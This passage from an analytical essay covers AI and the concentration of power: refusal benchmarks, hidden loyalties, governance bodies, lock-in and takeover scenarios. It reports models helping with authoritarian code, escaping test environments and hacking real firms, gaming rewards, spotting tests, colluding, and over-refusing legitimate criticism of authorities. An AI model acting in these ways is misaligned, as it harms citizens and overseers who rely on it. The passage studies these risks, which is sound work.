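If AI replaces people who could refuse to help a small group take power, it matters whether the AI would refuse. In March 2026, the political economist Andy Hall (*The Dictatorship Eval*, 2026) tested five leading models on 138 requests based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as surveillance of dissidents and organised disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT refused all the direct requests, Gemini refused most, Grok complied with half and DeepSeek complied with nearly 80 per cent. But all five nearly always complied when asked to do routine work on software whose authoritarian purpose was clear from the surrounding code.

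That result matters because officials rarely announce that they are building a dictatorship. An AI in this position is like a clerk who processes lists without asking what they are for. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic has since used Hall's test to train and evaluate Opus 4.8, which scored better than its predecessors. Training on a test makes the score less informative, so Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret.

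*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) put 576 requests about power to 24 models, half American and half Chinese. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6 per cent of requests to take it from someone else. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

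So models do refuse more often when a request involves taking power from a society. The remaining 58.7 per cent were not all failures, because none of the requests named an illegal method and some came from fiction. Average refusal rates for requests about power ranged from about 1 per cent for the most compliant model to 35 per cent for the strictest, and a group that can choose its model will not choose the strictest. The odds of refusal also roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which might slow a plot that relied on agents instructing other models.

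Whoever deploys a model can also change the attitudes it expresses. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure support for authoritarianism, along with more realistic writing tasks. The models' responses were much less authoritarian in the realistic tasks than in the questionnaires. But a simple instruction from the organisation deploying the model made the responses of 15 of the 17 more authoritarian. The test measured what the models wrote rather than what they would help someone do.

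AI models' refusals can protect rulers as well as citizens. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, and the models refused 75.4 per cent of the time. In more than half the cases they discussed reasons why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they often still declined. *An Export We Don't Want* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports a study that found a similar problem with political speech. Models refused 34 per cent of requests for material critical of the authorities in five countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14 per cent for five countries that don't.

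These findings complicate the proposal that AI should simply follow the law. That rule would help stop a coup under way, because the coup would be illegal. Once the plotters had rewritten the law, the same rule would make AI help them and refuse their opponents. A better rule would have to depend on how a government gained power, so developers would have to decide which governments count as legitimate.

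Hall's case against letting AI models decide what to refuse is that they often cannot tell ordinary administration from repression, and that a company that built in broad refusals could overrule an elected government. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic. But a model could refuse to help cancel an election without refusing to carry out disputed policies, and such a narrow rule would rarely obstruct a lawful government.

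### Which safeguards exist?

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to publish rules against helping with coups, look for hidden loyalties, and share powerful systems with several independent bodies. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that governments should buy from several suppliers, and that companies should restrict access to the training process, even for executives.

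| Safeguard | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published rules for how models behave | Anthropic and OpenAI publish such rules, but write and revise them themselves |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outside evaluators work inside both companies by agreement, but no reliable test exists |
| Shared access across branches of government | The voluntary framework of June 2026 gives early access to the executive branch only |
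| Several suppliers | The Pentagon buys from more than one company, but by choice |
| Limits on military AI | A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A 2025 California law protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition does not mention coups |

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is unusually direct in saying that Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally required. But it covers only Anthropic's main general-access models, and a group inside any AI company might be able to train a model without such rules. Free Systems argues more generally that a company's chief executive or a powerful official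 can always get round a model's restrictions, so the restraints have to come from outside the model.

Shared access to AI would provide such a restraint. If Congress, the courts and state governments had AI as capable as the president's, they could check official claims and search for abuses. But shared access would also give spies more places to steal a model from, so it conflicts with keeping the American lead. The government could reduce this conflict by letting other branches use a model without giving them a copy.

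Audits are the weakest part of the plan, because nobody can reliably find a well-hidden loyalty in a model. Checking who changed the model during training may work better than questioning the finished model. An inspector would need access to the company's internal records and independence from both the company and the president, since either could be behind the plot.

### Why other countries have a stake

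How the leading state is governed determines whose interests its power serves. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that weaker countries accepted American leadership after 1945 partly because elections, open debate and shared institutions limited how Washington could use its power. A group that seized power in the United States would inherit the chip controls, the nuclear arsenal and the military alliances without those limits. The country might remain as strong, but other governments would have less reason to follow it willingly.

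The possibility of a coup in the United States also gives Beijing another reason to doubt American promises of restraint. A Chinese lead in AI would carry a similar danger. Communist Party leaders face no competitive elections, but they depend on millions of officials and soldiers, and AI could let one leader rule without relying on the rest of the party.

Allies have a more direct reason to care about American safeguards. Governments that run their ministries on a closed American model cannot check whose instructions it ultimately follows. If someone seized power in Washington, those governments would have to replace the model quickly or trust the new rulers not to use it against them.

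## Can existing international institutions manage the change?

Existing institutions can help governments understand AI and discuss it with one another, but none can limit what the leading American and Chinese developers build. The American government opposes giving any institution that power. The European Union comes closest, because it can fine foreign companies or keep their models off its market, but by early December 2026 it had not used those powers against a leading AI company.

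### What institutions would have to do

To manage the change, institutions would have to share information about what AI systems can do, set limits, verify that everyone keeps to them, settle disputes, and spread the benefits to countries without their own AI industries. Powerful states lose little by sharing research, but inspections could expose their secrets, and limits could erase the leading state's advantage.

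These jobs depend on one another. A government that cannot check whether its rivals are complying will not accept a limit on its own AI, because a rival that cheated might gain a sudden and decisive advantage. Poorer countries also have little reason to help catch chip smugglers if the rules only protect another country's lead. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with a similar problem by promising help with nuclear energy to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

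In December 2022, China complained about the American chip controls to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which handles trade disputes. The United States replied that the WTO should not review measures taken for national security. It has also blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

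### Why AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons

Nuclear inspectors look for a few scarce materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and tries to account for all plutonium at the sites that governments declare. Enrichment plants leave particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors for test explosions.

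AI has no such material. The chips that train a dangerous model can serve ordinary customers the next day, and anyone with access to a finished model can copy it like any other file. Even with a model in hand, inspectors could not be sure what it could do, because models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

Hardware is much easier to count. ASML sells only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, TSMC makes most of the best chips, and large data centres show up on satellite images. Governments could therefore register each advanced chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a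 random sample of chips and rerun parts of the logged training to see whether it produced the saved records.

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. But better training methods reduce the number of chips a run needs. With a ninetyfold reduction like DeepSeek's over Grok 3, the forbidden run would need only about 110 chips, and inspectors would have to check roughly 27,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

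Sampling chips from the register would not find a chip that was missing from it. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, where its inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while the government ran a secret weapons programme. Governments gave the agency wider powers only after the Gulf War of 1991 had exposed the programme.

A limit on training compute would be simple to write but easy to set at the wrong level. Kaplan's figures imply that a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier. About 15,000 H200 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed could reach that ceiling in 100 days. They would use around 20 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres. A lower ceiling would catch more frontier models but also many harmless ones. A complete shutdown of large data centres would be much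 easier to verify, because a site that draws almost no power cannot be training a large model.

Biological weapons may be a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are, since laboratories use the same equipment for medicine and for weapons. The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons does not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after signing it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly to protect the secrets of American companies, and AI companies have at least as many secrets to protect. The AI inspectors that *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests would help only if both governments trusted the software.

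### The United Nations and the AI summits

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research for governments. They do not recommend policies or cover military uses. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July, pointed out that governments need evidence to govern AI well but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

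Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such panels need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence. The vote suggests that this panel has legitimacy almost everywhere except in the United States, the country that matters most. It also has no right to examine unreleased models, so it will usually learn about the most advanced systems late. Governments agreed on the first binding emission targets seven years after the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, whereas a frontier AI model stays at the frontier for about six months.

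The first Global Dialogue brought governments, companies, academics and civil society to Geneva for two days in July, as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes. In their September summary, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs must seek governments' agreement on priorities before the UN reviews its wider agreement on digital technology that September. On this timetable, the UN might have an agreed list of subjects by late 2027.

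A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release models whose risks they could not reduce enough. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary measures.

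The summits have attracted more countries but paid less attention to catastrophic risk. Their most useful legacy is probably the government testing centres that Britain and the United States announced around the time of the first summit. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together in 2026, which shows that governments can share detailed information about capabilities when they already trust each other.

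### China's organisation

China has founded its own institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

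So far WAICO has focused more on spreading benefits than on limiting risks. At the conference where it began, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, a useful but small number for so many countries. China's draft export controls would also give WAICO members easier access to restricted Chinese technology, which may be a stronger reason to join.

WAICO could not limit the leading developers, because the United States is not a member. It could restrain Chinese companies only if Beijing wanted it to, and Beijing can already restrain them itself. Its most likely effect is to give China a group of countries that use its technology and standards and may support it in other negotiations. But members do not have to choose sides. Indonesia and Brazil helped to found WAICO, and both still want American chips.

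### What Washington will accept

The American government accepts talks about AI but not international control of it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that too many international bodies had proposed "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of their standards. It told American officials to argue for rules that promote innovation and reflect American values.

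The administration still held this position in September 2026, when Washington and Beijing agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The administration also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

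Trump repeated the message to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow regulation to stifle it. He opposed "robust regulation" according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), but "globalist regulation" according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). The second wording fits American policy better, since his administration has restricted AI companies.

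Washington objects to international rules that other governments help to write, not to international rules as such. Its chip controls apply to companies and data centres all over the world, and it enforces them against people who never agreed to them.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September meeting they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have nonetheless compared the channel to the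 Cold War hotline.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the Shenzhen meeting that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). These exchanges would be more valuable than a hotline alone, because engineers could discuss problems before anything went wrong. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

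A warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In 2026 American companies' models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. If such a model broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the channel would work only if governments were willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A government might also stay silent to keep an advantage. For example, if an AI system found a new way to break encryption, the first country to learn of it could use it for spying.

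After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. It reports Xi's call for cooperation to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

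The agreement Bessent describes goes further than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the new agreement would work. An outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had thought about an AI system's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. The agreement also leaves both countries free to build whatever AI they like. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the new rule on overseas data centres took effect the day the leaders met. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect such curbs to test the improvement in relations.

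### Can the European Union bind foreign companies?

The EU has no leading AI company, but its market of about 450 million consumers gives it influence over foreign companies, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". A company that sells in Europe has to follow European rules there, and often follows them everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. AI is a hard test of this influence because European customers and American AI companies may need each other equally.

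The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to examine such models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

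The first enforcement case under the EU's AI rules may concern the escapes from test environments. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the case in October, after the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month at the earliest, over agents that hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face and three other firms. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

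*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the companies can argue that they meant to run a simulation and reached the real world by mistake. The Commission can reply that the damage was real, whatever they intended. The companies' argument would be much weaker for any model already on sale when they tested it.

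A broad exemption would leave the models that companies keep for internal use, often their strongest, outside the EU's rules. If the exemption were narrow, the EU would have some authority over laboratories in San Francisco, which the US government would probably resent. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country.

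Fines of this size would hurt large AI companies but not stop them. Banning a model from sale would be a stronger threat, but it would also hurt European businesses. Companies can also choose to keep their models out of Europe, as Meta did with one model in 2024 because it considered the rules unpredictable. European rules have the most influence over safety testing, because a company can't easily make a model safe in Europe and leave it unsafe in America. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply with the AI Act, though Meta refused. So the EU can bind foreign companies to some extent while they want to sell in Europe, but it can't force them to show it a model they don't sell there.

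### Does Beijing want limits?

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

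The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials may now take the danger seriously in public, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its own AI. China is some months behind the United States and short of chips, so a worldwide slowdown would hold it back less than the United States, and its leaders could favour one even if they didn't believe the warning. The essay also supports the case for the kind of international governance that China wants to lead.

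Some Chinese policy is consistent with the essay. In the same month, the government's planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. But Beijing would enforce these rules itself, on its own companies. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would reveal more about Beijing's intentions, because a government that planned to cheat would be unlikely to make one. Washington could also learn something by proposing a limit that applied equally to both countries, but it has shown no interest in doing so.

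### Do rules for AI need a dominant sponsor?

The lack of binding limits on AI fits hegemonic stability theory fairly well. The United States, as the strongest state, could sponsor rules for AI but does not want to, much as it was unwilling to lead the world economy between the wars. China is willing to sponsor an organisation but cannot bring the leading companies into it.

Keohane's theory better explains what governments have managed to build. The UN panel exists despite an American vote against it, and Washington and Beijing agreed to a warning channel because each would benefit from knowing that an incident was an accident. But governments still have to create nearly all the rules for AI, and Keohane considers creating rules the hard part.

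The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a dominant state can even be an obstacle to arms limits. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed to put atomic energy under international control and give up its weapons once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. In August 1967 the two countries presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then both had large arsenals and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and inspectors knew how to count nuclear material.

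Rivals can therefore build rules without a dominant sponsor, but probably not while one of them thinks it can win and neither can check what the other is doing. Washington and Beijing might agree more easily on keeping dangerous models away from terrorists than on restraining themselves, because that would not change which of them is ahead. If China caught up, limits on their own frontier AI would become more likely, but by Organski's reasoning the risk of war between them would also rise.

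## Who could end up in lasting control of the future?

Nobody could make their control of the world permanent with the AI of December 2026. A government or small group that had already gained overwhelming power might do so with more advanced systems, because it would no longer depend on people, who age and change their minds. AI systems could also end up in control if they took power suddenly or if people handed them one decision after another.

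### Why control might become permanent

Rulers have usually lost power because they died, their supporters turned against them, the public revolted or a foreign enemy defeated them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI could weaken most of these threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "value lock-in", in which a group entrenches its views so firmly that people cannot change them later.

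Robot police and AI surveillance could enforce a ruler's orders without tiring or having doubts. Researchers are already testing AI lie detectors, which might expose disloyal people before they acted. AI could also keep serving a ruler's aims after his death. Human supporters may waver, but a regime with a perfectly loyal AI model could save it and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that institutions run by AI could pursue the same aims for millions of years, since computers can find and repair errors in stored data.

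A regime that is secure at home can still lose a war. But if one country or alliance became much stronger than the rest of the world combined, it would have no outside rival and would in effect be a world government.

Even a very stable regime might not last for ever. One with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century would rise to 90 per cent, but the chance of surviving a thousand years would be only 37 per cent. Permanent control requires the yearly risk to keep falling towards zero.

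### Reasons to doubt it

A saved copy of a model stays loyal but goes out of date. A regime with rivals would have to keep building better models, and each new generation might have slightly different aims. Patell and Guest point out that developers already struggle to steer AI reliably, and that steering it across many generations would presumably be harder. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the regime's aims, those aims would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving 50 generations. A world government could avoid this problem if it stopped improving its AI, so this objection to lasting control is weakest in the most worrying case.

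Preserving a regime's principles also does not settle how to apply them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare stored AI models to constitutions and scriptures, which last partly because people can copy them exactly. But the US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and forbade it in schools in 1954 under the same clause of the constitution. A saved model would be more consistent, because copying it preserves the interpreter as well as the text. It would still face situations its makers had not imagined, and nobody can be sure how it would behave in them.

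These doubts apply mainly to control that lasts for thousands of years. They give less reason to expect that a regime with loyal AI would fall within a century.

### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible futures. It arranges them by whether one actor or several develop AGI and by whom AGI empowers.

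| Who gains power | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** the United States and its allies share rules and deny chips to rivals | **The New '90s:** the American government controls AGI and decides who else may use it |
| American adversaries | **Cold War 2:** China draws level and the United States loses its clear advantage | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI suits China's political system better than America's |
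| Neither | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI becomes cheap, and companies, criminals and small states all use it | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems escape human control and work together |
| Nobody, because development stops | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly break | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China risks war rather than fall behind for good |

Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 experts and chose the eight scenarios that would matter most if they happened, rather than the most likely ones. They also assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. None of these scenarios leaves a company or a few people in secure control of AGI, although MacAskill and Moorhouse take that possibility seriously.

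### One country, a coalition or two powers

For the United States to gain control alone, as in The New '90s, other countries would have to be more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. The American government would also have to take direct control of AI, which it does in the scenario because AI helps attackers more than defenders. Finally, the country would have to rely far less on others than it does now, when its best chips come from Taiwan. This is the hardest of the three conditions to meet. The United States could lose its lead if its models were stolen or an ally withheld chips or machines. Only Americans, about 4 per cent of the world's people, could vote on how their country used its power. But as long as American elections continued, a new government could change course, so this outcome would be easier to reverse than a dictatorship.

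China could gain control alone if AGI helped authoritarian governments more than democracies. In Authoritarian Advantage, China uses AGI widely and sells surveillance systems abroad, while unemployment and disinformation divide the United States. Pavel and colleagues think AGI could also solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which officials tell a leader only what he wants to hear. That is doubtful, because chatbots already tend to agree with their users, and one trained to please a leader might flatter him as his officials do. A shortage of chips could also stop China from gaining control. If China did gain control, the party leadership would decide for everyone, and most Chinese citizens would have little more say than foreigners.

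To keep control, an American-led coalition would need a lasting lead and agreement among its members. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted such a coalition to offer China a deal once the coalition was clearly winning. In Amadori and colleagues' account of his plan, China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of its benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War. A coalition of the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea would represent about 1.1 billion people, or 13 per cent of the world's population. Voters in all of these countries would have some say, though Americans would have the most. The coalition could break up if its smaller members came to fear the United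 States more than China.

Two powers could instead remain roughly equal, as in Cold War 2, if AGI stayed too expensive for anyone else and neither made a sudden breakthrough. A war over Taiwan could upset this balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might make the balance last if each government programmed its automated forces to obey a treaty and let the other verify this, or if both let neutral "treaty bots" enforce it. Such a treaty might bind them even if both came to regret it. Smaller countries would have some influence while the two powers competed for their support, but would lose it if the two agreed to divide the world between them.

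### A few people, or a great many

To take lasting control, a company or small group would need exclusive access to the best AI and enough machines that follow its orders to replace soldiers and officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a leading company might build an automated army from scratch if robots could rapidly produce more robots. A government that noticed in time could stop it by force, so the company would need secrecy or official help. Of the outcomes in which humans stay in control, this is the worst for most people because hardly anyone would have a say afterwards.

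In The Wild Frontier, by contrast, nobody can keep AGI to themselves. Export controls fail, companies publish their models or thieves steal them, and the least careful developers release dangerous systems. Pavel and colleagues compare this to American fears that nuclear weapons would spread. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. That history is weak reassurance about AI, because models are easy to copy, whereas bomb material is scarce.

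This outcome would give the most people a say, but it may be the least likely to last. Frequent attacks and accidents could frighten citizens into accepting a strong government that promised order, or one actor could pull ahead of the others. This outcome would be more stable if AI helped defenders at least as much as attackers.

### Could AI systems take control suddenly?

Rendall and colleagues describe losing control of AI as the third danger of an AI race, after losing the race and starting a war. They explain that developers train models by rewarding certain behaviour, but the reward only approximates what developers want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn it. A model can also behave well in training for many reasons, so developers may not discover its real goals until it meets new circumstances. Tests may not reveal those goals either, since frontier models can often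 recognise when they are being tested.

A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them, if they were an obstacle to its goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and stays switched on. Whatever its final goal, it could therefore try to gain power, spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running.

The AGI Coup assumes that AI systems develop goals that conflict with ours, that their supervisors miss this or fail to correct it, that the systems cooperate with one another, and that together they can overpower governments. Pavel and colleagues cite early evidence that language models can collude, but on a far smaller scale. They also note that human supervisors often defer to automated judgements, especially when they have to decide quickly.

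Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of this year's break-ins by AI models as evidence that some models knowingly break rules to earn a reward. The break-ins give some support to the first two assumptions, but they do not show that any model was trying to take over, and no model has come close to overpowering a government. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, just over half said there was at least a 10 per cent chance that uncontrolled AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. These are opinions about something that has never happened, but they are hard to dismiss because many of the researchers build the technology.

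Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and rewards secrecy. Having more developers also raises the risk. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone.

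### Could people hand over control gradually?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. People steer economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Both also serve people because they cannot run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

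About 60 per cent of American output goes to paying for work, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach ordinary people, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals that let AI decide. Governments would encourage the change without meaning to, because they tax and regulate employment much more heavily than AI. People would also have less reason to learn skills that AI might soon replace, which would make workers easier to replace.

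In the milder version, "relative disempowerment", people become richer through share ownership or government payments but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

Drago and Laine's intelligence curse leaves a few rulers or owners in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think that even they might lose control, because AI would work too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Owners could order obedient AI to slow down and explain itself, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who did so would fall behind those who did not. This reply is convincing for companies in a market or states in a race, but not for a world government with no competitors. So a world of many competing powers would be safer from dictatorship but more exposed to gradual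 disempowerment.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters could interrupt it, and American communities have already blocked some data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to overcome such resistance by influencing politics and public opinion. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and say that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

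### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give superintelligent AI the power to make decisions. The dispute began on 25 November with an Axios article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to such systems, and in many cases should. She also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions, and used the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box" for the disputed future.

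Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke up for human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Without naming Anthropic, they warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He added that people should not give up legitimate government or the right to decide for themselves to gain efficiency or security. He also objected to Axios's account of his views, writing that "no one who had carefully read my writing" could reasonably have concluded this. Mills, in *Anthropic CEO pushes back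 on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reported that he accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

Axios stood by its article, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The accounts of the employees' opinions and the company's position may both be accurate, because employees can disagree with their chief executive.

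Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it carry out tasks. His examples of tasks in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thinks more independence for AI in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases". He also said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

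His distinction is hardest to maintain for that last activity. Writing software is a task, but when the software is the next AI model, whoever does the task helps to decide how later systems will behave. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude already wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies just as much to Meta and OpenAI, which also sell AI that replaces human decisions. All these leaders say that people should stay in charge, so a better test is which decisions their companies refuse to automate when a competitor automates them.

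### Why would the leader share control?

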